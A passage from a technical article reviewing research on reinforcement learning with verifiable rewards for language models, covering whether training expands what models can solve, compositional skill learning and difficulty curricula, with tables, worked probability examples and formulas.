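| 16 rollouts, 225 steps | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 steps | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 steps | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts, 419 steps | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

The larger groups helped slightly. After about 140 hours, the 512-rollout model was ahead by 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 problems, which is enough problems to make that difference statistically reliable.

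Larger groups waste fewer rollouts on hard problems. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.001, a group of 16 rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers only 1.6% of the time, while a group of 512 does 40% of the time. In practice, the share of rollouts that dynamic sampling kept rose from 41% to 62%.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They model one update on a set of possible tokens, some correct and some wrong. Reinforcing correct tokens that were sampled, and penalising wrong ones, always raises the total probability of being correct. The only possible harm comes from tokens that nobody sampled. After N draws, the expected size of that effect for a token with probability p is proportional to

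$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

This effect shrinks as the group size N grows, so large groups make harmful updates less likely. However, a correct answer with a probability of 0.0001 still has a 95% chance of not appearing in 512 draws. Missing it has little effect because p² is tiny, so a small effect doesn't mean the model has found the answer. The simulation that supports the argument started with at least 7% of the probability on correct tokens, so it shows how a model can avoid losing correct answers but gives little evidence about finding a first one.

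The scores in the table are first-try averages, so they can't show whether BroRL solved any problems the model couldn't solve before. Models often make about 80% of their accuracy gain in the first few steps, and Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes fitting a curve to early results to predict a run's peak accuracy. That predicted peak is also an average, so it can't show whether further training would solve new problems.

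### From no successes to nearly every problem

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training can teach a model something new. The evidence comes from DELTA, a collection of programming problems that the researchers generated from templates. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose its next step based on colour. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

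Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 HAS test problems with 128 tries at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average pass rate below about 0.025%, at 95% confidence. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS problems:

1. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO made no progress, because every group was all wrong.
2. With a reward for the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. It still wrote almost no fully correct programs.
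3. From that point, they switched back to the right-or-wrong reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The trained model also solved the test problems. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for when a neural network abruptly begins to generalise after long training.

The long plateau probably contained many successes. With 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, 450 steps produce about 346,000 programs. If even one in 1,000 was correct, the model had about 350 successes to learn from. Partial credit had raised the pass rate from near zero to a level GRPO could use. This is a real gain in ability by most standards, but a right-or-wrong reward could not have started it. ProRL also gave partial credit for puzzles and programs, which may be one reason its clearest gains came on puzzles.

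The same sudden rise occurred with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and with the Qwen model on two other sets of problems. It didn't occur on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit improved the score a little but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Practice on related problems could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Sun and colleagues trained the model on some easy families, then on one of two families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master HAS after training on the family that involved recognising patterns on the tape, but made little progress on HAS after training on the one that involved reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them.

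To test how far a new skill carries over, they used a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Here the base model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so they used a right-or-wrong reward throughout. After a plateau of about 200 steps, success on the training problems jumped to about 70%. The table shows the results on other problems.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
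|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Combinations of features practised separately | 60–70% |
| Special periodic motion | Near zero |

In the last case, the starting conditions make a ball bounce back and forth along the same line forever. A fully general simulator would handle this too, so the model's programs were probably less general than their scores on ordinary scenes suggest.

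### How many successes a run needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such sudden rises. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games for which the researchers knew the right action exactly. When the right action was rare, each run either learned it everywhere or didn't learn it at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the expected number of groups in which that action succeeded, which the researchers could calculate before training. A run had even odds of learning the action when this number was about 35.

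A run with 16 rollouts per group would need about 240 groups to reach that number for an action that succeeds once in 100 tries, and about 22,000 groups for one that succeeds once in 10,000. The threshold changed with the model and the training settings, so these figures may not hold for large language models. But they suggest why a short run could fail to teach something that a long one would, and why repeated practice on one kind of problem helps.

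More training does not help if the model never succeeds. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. In a longer run on eight physical mechanisms, there were seven for which the model never earned a reward when the usual formula failed, despite about 8,500 attempts at each. Neither more training nor a different reward helped.

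### New methods late in training

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a task where they could check every step a model wrote. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters using simple rules, then used GRPO to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter. The reward depended only on the final letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens allowed.

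The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 tries each. After training, it could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 tries, because it had learned to combine steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in a single step. The model began using such shortcuts more often after about 5,000 updates, and after about 12,500 it used them more often than it applied rules one at a time. In a much shorter run, it would only have gotten better at the basic rules.

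These problems are hard partly because of the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of them by applying one rule at a time. The trained model's shortcuts are still new in a useful sense, because pretraining contained only single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen3-4B. After training, it could simplify logic circuits within 16 tries in ways it had rarely managed in 1,024 tries before.

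After reinforcement learning, larger models can also solve problems in specialised areas that they didn't solve before. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 tries, 33 of about 300 test problems were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only before it, a much better ratio than ProRL's. But the gap between the starting and trained models was still shrinking, from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had only 11 problems left to solve. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two tries than its base model with 16, but 16 tries are too few to show what the base model can't do.

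### What AlphaZero shows

The best-known example of reinforcement learning creating skill is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and its neural network started with random parameters. After playing 44 million games against itself, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

Even the random network gave every legal move some probability, so it could in principle have played any of AlphaZero's later games. If an ability is new only when the starting model had no chance of showing it, AlphaZero gained no new ability. That standard is too strict, because reinforcement learning can clearly take a system from practically no skill to mastery. Whether RLVR does so for language models depends on several ways its training differs from AlphaZero's.

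A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens at each step, often thousands of times per answer. Random moves sometimes win a game of chess against a random opponent, but random tokens practically never form a correct proof. A language model therefore needs pretraining to succeed at all, and that pretraining strongly affects which solutions it tries.

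AlphaZero also always had an opponent of the right strength because it played against itself. Every game that wasn't drawn had a winner, whether the players were beginners or experts. A mathematics problem doesn't become easier for a weak model, so trainers have to supply suitable problems. AlphaZero also searched ahead before each move and trained its network to imitate the result. This gave it a training signal for every move, whereas ordinary RLVR gives one reward for a whole answer.

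The amount of training differs as well. A DELTA run of 1,000 steps produces about 768,000 answers, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games. ProRL comes closer, since 3,000 steps with the settings that *BroRL* lists for it would use about 25 million answers, not counting those removed by dynamic sampling. But ProRL spread them over five areas and about 100 kinds of puzzle, while AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game. So the number of attempts alone doesn't explain why ProRL's gains in reach were so much smaller.

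### Results in research mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in research mathematics, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nobody had published solutions, so the systems can't have memorised them. Trained systems can therefore produce mathematics that is new to people and aren't limited to repeating known solutions.

These results don't show how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning. The base model may have been able to find a solution even if it was new to mathematicians. These systems also combine reinforcement learning with much larger pretraining, other fine-tuning, software tools and a lot of computation per problem. A system that makes thousands of attempts and has a program check each proof can succeed even with a very low pass rate, and a base model might be able to do the same.

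To isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to test the model from before that training on the same problems, with the same tools, token limit, number of attempts and checker. The earlier model might fail only because it had never learned to use the tools, so it would first need some fine-tuning on them. If it still failed with a token limit and number of attempts at which the trained model succeeded repeatedly, that would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had expanded the range of research mathematics problems the model could solve in practice.

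## Can training teach a model to combine skills it already has?

Nobody knows exactly what was in a large language model's pretraining data, so when a trained model solves a new problem, it is hard to tell whether it has combined familiar steps for the first time. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by using synthetic tasks, in which they invent some basic operations, teach them to a model, and test it on combinations they kept out of its training.

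Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results. In some, a model that had practiced only single operations could solve chains of them. In others, a model that had mastered every operation still couldn't reliably chain two.

### Better steps and longer chains

Making individual steps more reliable raises the pass rate more when a solution is longer. If a problem takes 20 independent steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 0.6 to 0.9, the pass rate goes from 0.004% to 12%. An evaluator who allowed 128 tries would almost certainly see no successes before training and several after it, even though the model had learned no new steps or new ways of combining them.

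Wang and colleagues, who count such a jump as a new capability, tested whether it happens in practice. They generated problems in four unusual algebraic systems. One adds forward and backward distances, written in base 7 with letters in place of digits. For example, going forward by "ad" (3) and back by "ef" (33) is the same as going back by "ec" (30). Another system uses the moves of a Rubik's Cube. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

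A base model failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it had a pass rate of at least 12.5% on 22.6% of these problems, and its average pass rate on that subset was about 60%. Chance can't explain this, because a problem with no successes in 128 attempts probably has a true pass rate below 2.3%. Even at 2.3%, we would expect only about three successes in another 128 attempts, compared with 16 at a pass rate of 12.5%.

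Wang and colleagues also measured the model's accuracy on each step separately, giving it the correct result of the previous step. They multiplied these accuracies and compared the product with the model's accuracy on the whole problem. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96, so problems with easier steps tended to be easier overall. The step-by-step account predicts that the product equals the accuracy on the whole problem, but the two can be highly correlated without being equal.

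The paper's main illustration also overstates what 128 tries can show. A model with a 0.3 chance of success on each of five steps has a pass rate of 0.24%, so it would solve the problem at least once in 128 tries 27% of the time. The paper treats the problem as one the model never solves in those tries.

Despite these gains, training made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models lost little. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to a training objective that rewards average performance over all problems, without preserving performance on any particular one.

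This account depends on the model already being able to carry the result of one step into the next. Models trained on a lot of algebra can probably do this for a sum of several terms. A model without that ability would gain much less from doing each step better.

### Practice on pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied such a model. (This is a different team from the one that studied overtraining.) They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbours, which turns "tihess" into "tihes". Another deletes vowels, which would turn that result into "ths". The training had two stages:

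1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the code of one function and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The model now had to remember what each name meant.
2. The model then trained by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no code. One version practised single functions, another practised pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and a third practised both. The test combinations used functions that the researchers had left out of this stage.

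After practice on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right. If chaining functions caused no additional errors, it would have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved less than 25% of pairs and almost no triples. After practice on pairs, it solved 64% of pairs, 27% of triples and about 15% of problems with four functions. Accuracy on single functions was therefore not enough for this model to chain them reliably, and what it learned from pairs carried over to longer chains.

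The ability to combine functions carried over imperfectly to longer chains. A model that solves 64% of pairs and is equally accurate on every function should solve 51% of triples. The model solved fewer, so the later functions in a chain were evidently harder, perhaps because several of them lengthen the string.

On hard problems, the lead of the model trained on single functions and pairs over the starting model grew with more tries, the opposite of a crossover. On problems with five functions, the lead was 4 percentage points with one try and about 25 points with roughly 1,000. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve given enough tries, the lead shrank, as it did in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues.

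Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the answers to triples by type of error. Without this training, more than half the answers ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After training on pairs, the first kind of error disappeared, and most failures came from a mistake in working out a single function.

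The first stage of training may have created the weakness that the second stage repaired. Llama-3.1 must have seen many nested function calls in ordinary code. Fine-tuning it on 116,000 examples with one function each could have trained it to apply only one. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions may have restored an old ability as well as building a new one. Testing the original Llama model on nested functions, with the functions' code in the prompt, would help to separate these two effects.

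The method of training also mattered. Yuan and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs. They sampled answers, kept the correct ones and trained the model to reproduce them. After several rounds, the model solved only 15% of pairs and never more than 2.6% of triples. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also reports that rejection fine-tuning on a letter-rewriting task helped early and then levelled off. One difference is that GRPO makes wrong answers less probable as well as correct ones more probable.

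Training on strings also helped with a different task. A model that had learned both the string functions and basic Countdown arithmetic solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither run contained any Countdown puzzles. A model that had trained on pairs of string functions but never learned the Countdown arithmetic failed completely. The skill of combining steps seems to carry over between tasks, but only to a task whose steps the model has already learned.

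How hard a combination is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. Park and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning on Countdown generalized to puzzles with more numbers and to structures absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced expressions such as (3 × 5) + (7 × 2) before deep, lopsided ones. Among expressions of the same depth, they had lasting trouble with those that nest on the right, such as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)), which a formula that only counts steps can't explain.

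### Chains that the model never completes

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a model that had the separate skills but didn't learn to combine them. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the task was arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with totals wrapping around at 11, so 7 + 10 = 6. Random symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to apply. Others gave the final number and asked for the starting one. The researchers also linked problems into chains, with the answer to one part appearing in the next.

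The model first learned from 2,048 worked solutions, then trained with GRPO on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on the longer chains when the worked solutions included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when they contained only separate problems.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, but the two experiments started training on chains of different lengths. The Llama model trained on chains of two, some of which it could already solve, while the Qwen model started on chains of at least three. If the Qwen model never solved one, every answer in every group was wrong and GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Starting its reinforcement learning on chains of two would have made a closer comparison.

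The difficulty of the training problems made a large difference even without chains. The researchers prepared three kinds of model on problems with two to five operations. One learned to work backwards from the result, one to work forwards from the start, and one saw both methods in random order. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on problems with six to nine operations.

| Reinforcement learning | Backward only | Forward only | Both methods |
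|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| On 2–5 operations | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| On 6–9 operations | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

Practice on the easier problems made the two single-method models worse at the harder ones. These models already solved nearly all the easier problems that suited their method, so many of their groups of answers were probably all correct. Practice on harder problems raised the backward model's accuracy from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that ask for the starting number, which suit its method.

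The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 steps which one to use for each kind of problem. The other two models never developed the method they had not seen, and their overall accuracy stayed below 60%. In this experiment, reinforcement learning helped a model choose between methods it already knew and use them more reliably, but it did not teach any model a new method.

### Single operations or whole sequences

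A trainer with limited time might prefer to practise single skills, since short problems take less computation and are easier to mark. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences of them. The tasks involved data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

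They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one kind of problem or the other for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. Practice on sequences generally improved accuracy on both kinds of problem, while practice on single operations mainly improved single operations. How little it helped with sequences depended on their structure:

- **One operation repeated:** practice on single insertions improved accuracy on sequences of insertions slightly.
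- **Different operations mixed:** when sequences switched between insertion and deletion, it helped little or not at all. The same was true of an OLMo model and a Llama model.
- **Branches that merge:** when the model had to work out several intermediate results and combine them later, accuracy soon fell to near zero as problems grew. All the models did the single steps of this task almost perfectly.

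*OMEGA* reports a similar gap in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on those skills, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training provided no incentive to combine skills.

He and colleagues explain the gap with a bound on the probability of failure. Let ε be the model's error rate on single-operation training problems, and T the number of operations in a sequence. Then

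$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\varepsilon,\qquad C_T=\max_c\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}$$

Here c is a situation, meaning an operation together with its input. The term q(c) is how often that situation occurs in single-operation training, and μ_t(c) is how often it occurs at step t of a sequence that has been correct so far. If every situation is equally common in both, C_T equals T, so an error rate of 1% guarantees a failure rate of at most 20% over 20 operations. If one situation is five times as common in sequences as in training, C_T is at least 100 for the same 20 operations, and the bound is uninformative because it is at least 100%.

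The bound explains why success on single operations doesn't ensure success on sequences, but it doesn't prove that a model will fail on them. Good results on sequences do imply good results on the single operations that begin them, because a model that completes a sequence must usually have got the first operation right.

For the same number of training steps, training on sequences of five to ten operations gave five to ten times as much practice as training on single operations. That advantage could explain why training on sequences worked so well for single operations. It hardly explains the failure on merging branches, where accuracy on the single operations was already close to perfect.

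Similarly, in a small test with software tools, models trained on requests that need one function call did poorly on requests that need several, while training on several calls worked for both. Practice on sequences raised accuracy only modestly when He and colleagues tested models on tasks that required skills absent from training, such as working in more than one dimension.

### Linking ordinary mathematics problems

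Combining problems also gives a trainer a use for those that have become too easy. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, the share it solved in every rollout passed 50% within 50 steps and later settled near 75%. A difficulty filter would drop all of these. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, instead used a language model to link problems into harder ones:

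1. Take a problem with a numerical answer and give the answer a name. For example, the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3 add up to 7, so call that sum X.
2. Take a second problem and replace one of its numbers, such as 1, with Y.
3. State the relation between the two, in this case that Y is 6 less than X.

The model has to solve the first problem to find Y. The linked problem has the same answer as the second problem, so the trainer needs no new answer key. Since order matters, 12,000 problems allow up to 144 million pairs. Xu and colleagues built about 199,000 of them.

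They tested whether training on linked pairs of problems also helped with three linked problems. The table compares training on pairs with ordinary training on the original MATH problems. The last two columns show the average over six standard benchmarks after training on 12,000 problems of either kind. All figures are first-try accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Three linked problems, ordinary training | Three linked problems, trained on pairs | Benchmarks, ordinary training | Benchmarks, trained on pairs |
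|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3 | 69.4 | 28.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4 | 73.7 | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 80.4 | 37.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.5 | 78.4 | 29.2 | 40.7 |

The gains on three linked problems are large, but they could occur without a new ability to combine skills. If the three parts were independent and equally hard, the 4B model's improvement would match a rise in accuracy from 74% to 89% on each part. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the unusual wording. Because these are first-try scores, they can't show whether the models solved any chains that remained unsolvable after ordinary training.

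Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with model size. This conclusion depends mostly on the largest model, which scored 8 points lower on the benchmark than the 14B model after ordinary training. They suggest that the largest model is more sensitive to the training settings because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. An unusually poor ordinary training run for that model would also make the benefit appear to grow with size.

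Their controls give better evidence that the link between problems matters. With the 4B model, putting two unlinked problems in one prompt lowered the benchmark average to 24.8%. Telling the model the value of X gave 28.0%, about the same as ordinary training. The average reached 30.3% only when the model had to find X and use it. The reward depends only on the final answer, but it also encourages the model to find X correctly, because a model that gets X wrong will rarely get the final answer right. Only 0.43% of the rollouts they analysed had a wrong X and a correct final answer.

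In another test, researchers took a partly trained 4B model and kept only the 7,200 problems it solved in every rollout. Sampling up to 32 answers per problem to find a mistake raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points. Linking the problems into harder ones raised it by 2.7 points, with eight rollouts each. So problems a model almost always solves can still be useful when combined.

### How much must pretraining supply?

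In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each with two to ten arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

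On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, the result depended on the training set. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model could solve some of them in 128 tries. Training on these raised pass@128 on problems of the same length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored near zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which were too hard for the base model, did not bring such gains.

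Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same pretrained model. Testing it on familiar problems would suggest that training only sharpens existing abilities, but a researcher who trained and tested it slightly beyond its range would find that it solved new problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails with one try but solves with many. Choosing only problems with a pass rate close to one half would exclude the hardest of these.

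They also varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular story setting. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of every length. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model did not learn to solve longer problems in it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in that setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

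The model needed only the simplest examples of the new setting, but a fair number of them, since one per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, and nobody has shown whether they need the same percentage, the same number of examples or something else.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to learn by predicting text, but from a narrower collection. They used worked problems with 11 to 14 operations and divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Devoting about 20% to reinforcement learning gave the best first-try accuracy on problems of that length, but 80% was better for problems with 15 to 20 operations. Worked solutions efficiently taught the model to solve the problems they covered,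 while reinforcement learning did more to extend that ability to longer ones.

### Missing steps and missing combinations

A pass rate near zero can mean that the model is bad at the steps or that it never puts them together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separately measures whether the model can carry out each step in isolation and whether it ever produces a complete solution within the number of samples that training allows. Qu found that models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if training never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of training on worked combinations was enough to change that.

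This distinction explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. The models of Wang and colleagues could still improve a lot on single steps and seem to have known how to chain them, so practicing single steps was enough. The Llama model of Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, knew the functions but rarely combined them, and it improved when it trained on pairs it could sometimes solve. In the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, even the shortest training chains were probably too hard for the model before it learned from worked examples of pairs. Partial credit helped in a similar way in DELTA.

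A difficulty filter can't tell whether a model is unreliable at the individual steps of a problem or unable to combine them. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Eight rollouts will all fail 98% of the time. They would also all fail if the model knew every step but couldn't combine them. Practice on the separate steps should help in the first case, but in the second the model needs shorter combinations or worked examples. A trainer could find out which it is by testing the steps one at a time. This is easy in a synthetic task but much harder for an ordinary mathematics problem, where there is often more than one way to divide a solution into steps.

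## Do curricula carry a model to problems beyond its starting reach?

A fixed difficulty band runs out of useful problems as the model masters them. If the trainer keeps re-estimating pass rates, the band moves on to problems that used to be too hard. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues found that many problems changed between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000 of a run. A band that follows these changes is a kind of curriculum, meaning training that goes from easier to harder material.

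A curriculum might prepare a model step by step for problems it could never have learned from directly. Or it might only help the model reach the same score faster than training in random order would.

### Earlier work on curricula

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) set out the modern form of the idea in *Curriculum Learning*. In one experiment, a neural network learned to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and it did better if it first trained only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less. In their formal definition, a curriculum gradually gives more weight to harder examples until training covers the full set.

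Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) let the model's own errors set the order in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*. Let v_i be 1 if training uses example i and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ_i(w) the model's loss (its error) on that example with parameters w, and r(w) a penalty on overly complex models. Training then minimises

$$r(w)+\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(w)-\lambda\sum_i v_i$$

Including an example adds its loss to the objective and subtracts λ, so including exactly the examples with a loss below λ minimizes the objective. The algorithm alternates between choosing examples and fitting the parameters, and raises λ each time. If three examples had fixed losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5, a λ of 0.5 would select the first, a λ of 1 the first two, and a λ of 3 all of them.

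Self-paced learning begins with the easiest examples, while a difficulty band removes them, because supervised learning and GRPO use different kinds of feedback. In supervised learning, every example comes with its answer, so easy examples give a new model reliable guidance. But GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model already solves every time.

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) proposed a different rule in *Teacher–Student Curriculum Learning*, where a "teacher" algorithm picks the tasks on which the student's score is changing fastest. Falling scores also count, so the algorithm returns to tasks the student is forgetting. In Minecraft, this let an agent solve a maze that it never solved when trained on that maze alone.

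Measuring progress can avoid a mistake that a difficulty band makes. If some yes-or-no questions have a random answer key, the model will always get about half of them right, so a band around 0.5 will keep selecting them. A teacher that measures progress will mostly skip them, because the score has no lasting trend. But when the model has never solved a task, measuring progress gives the teacher no more information than a band would, because a score that stays at zero also shows no progress.

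The closest forerunner of the moving band comes from robotics. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to reach many positions. They defined goals of intermediate difficulty as those the robot reached with a probability between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9, and trained a second network to propose more of them. In a maze, the goals spread further out as the robot improved. The method suits mazes because a robot that can reach one point can usually learn to reach a point slightly further on, whereas mathematics problems have no such natural arrangement.

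The order of training examples often matters little in supervised learning. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) trained image classifiers on examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and at random. On standard benchmarks the order made hardly any difference, although easy-to-hard training helped when training time was short or the labels were noisy. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that language models went through the same phases of learning whether the data was in random order or followed one of three curricula, and that differences in training stability were smaller in larger models.

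There is more reason to expect the order of problems to matter in RLVR than in supervised training. A supervised model can learn something from a hard example even at the start of training, but GRPO gets no training signal from a group of sampled answers that are all wrong.

### A chain of four levels

An invented example shows when a moving band should help. A training set has problems at four levels of difficulty. The model's pass rate is 0.1 on level 1 and 0.001 on each of the others. Once the model masters a level, its pass rate on the next one rises to 0.1. Training uses groups of eight rollouts, and the model needs 200 mixed groups to master a level.

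At a pass rate of 0.1, 57% of groups are mixed, so getting 200 mixed groups requires sampling about 350 groups in total. At a pass rate of 0.001, only 0.8% are mixed, so getting 200 requires sampling about 25,000.

| Training | Groups needed to master level 4 |
|---|---|
| Level 4 only | 25,000 |
| All levels, in random order | 5,600 |
| A moving band | 1,400 |

The moving band uses 350 groups on each level in turn. Random order reaches the same level, but three quarters of its groups go to levels that are already mastered or still too hard, so the band is four times faster here. In practice its advantage would be smaller, because it has to use some rollouts to find out which problems are now in range.

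A filter that runs once at the start does much worse. With eight rollouts per problem, it removes more than 99% of the problems at levels 2 to 4. The model masters level 1, and its pass rate on level 2 rises to 0.1, but the filter has left hardly any level 2 problems to train on.

A narrow pass-rate band such as 0.3–0.7 would also slow progress to harder levels, because it would discard more than nine tenths of the mixed groups from a level the model has just begun to solve, at a pass rate of 0.1.

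Whether the climb counts as a new ability depends on the number of tries. Before training, the model's pass rate on level 4 is 0.001, so it is almost certain to solve a level 4 problem within 8,192 tries. But suppose the starting pass rate falls a hundredfold with each level, to 0.001 on level 2, 0.00001 on level 3 and 0.0000001 on level 4, and that mastering a level raises the pass rate on every later level a hundredfold. The band still needs 1,400 groups, because each level's pass rate has risen to 0.1 by the time the band reaches it. Training on level 4 alone would now produce one mixed group in 1.25 million. With the band, the chance of solving a level 4 problem within 8,192 tries would rise from 0.08% to near 100%, which is a new ability by most practical standards.

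A curriculum stalls if mastering one level doesn't help with the next. If the success rate on level 3 is still 0.001 after the model masters level 2, learning level 3 takes another 25,000 groups, about 18 times as many as the whole curriculum would have taken otherwise. This can happen with real tasks. In DELTA, Sun and colleagues found that only one of two similarly difficult problem families prepared the model for a harder one.

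Training also stalls if the data has a gap in difficulty. Without any level 3 problems, the model never masters level 3, so level 4 stays out of range. A moving band can't fix this, because it only chooses among the problems in the pool.

### Multiplication with and without gaps

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to multiply two numbers of equal length. When they trained it only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, its accuracy at that length passed 90% within 100 steps. When they trained it only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy at that length stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

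They then mixed lengths in random order. When the mix included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned them in order from shortest to longest and eventually got some nine-digit problems right. When it included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero. The second mix had more than twice the share of nine-digit problems, so the intermediate lengths mattered more than practice on the longest one.

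A similar comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base is less controlled because the mixes also differed in maximum difficulty. The closely spaced mix went up to ten digits and the widely spaced one up to 18.

Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, since nobody scheduled the order. They explain it with a simplified model that already knows every operation and has to apply the right ones in sequence. If Δ is roughly its chance of getting a step right, the learning signal from a problem with L steps is proportional to

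$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

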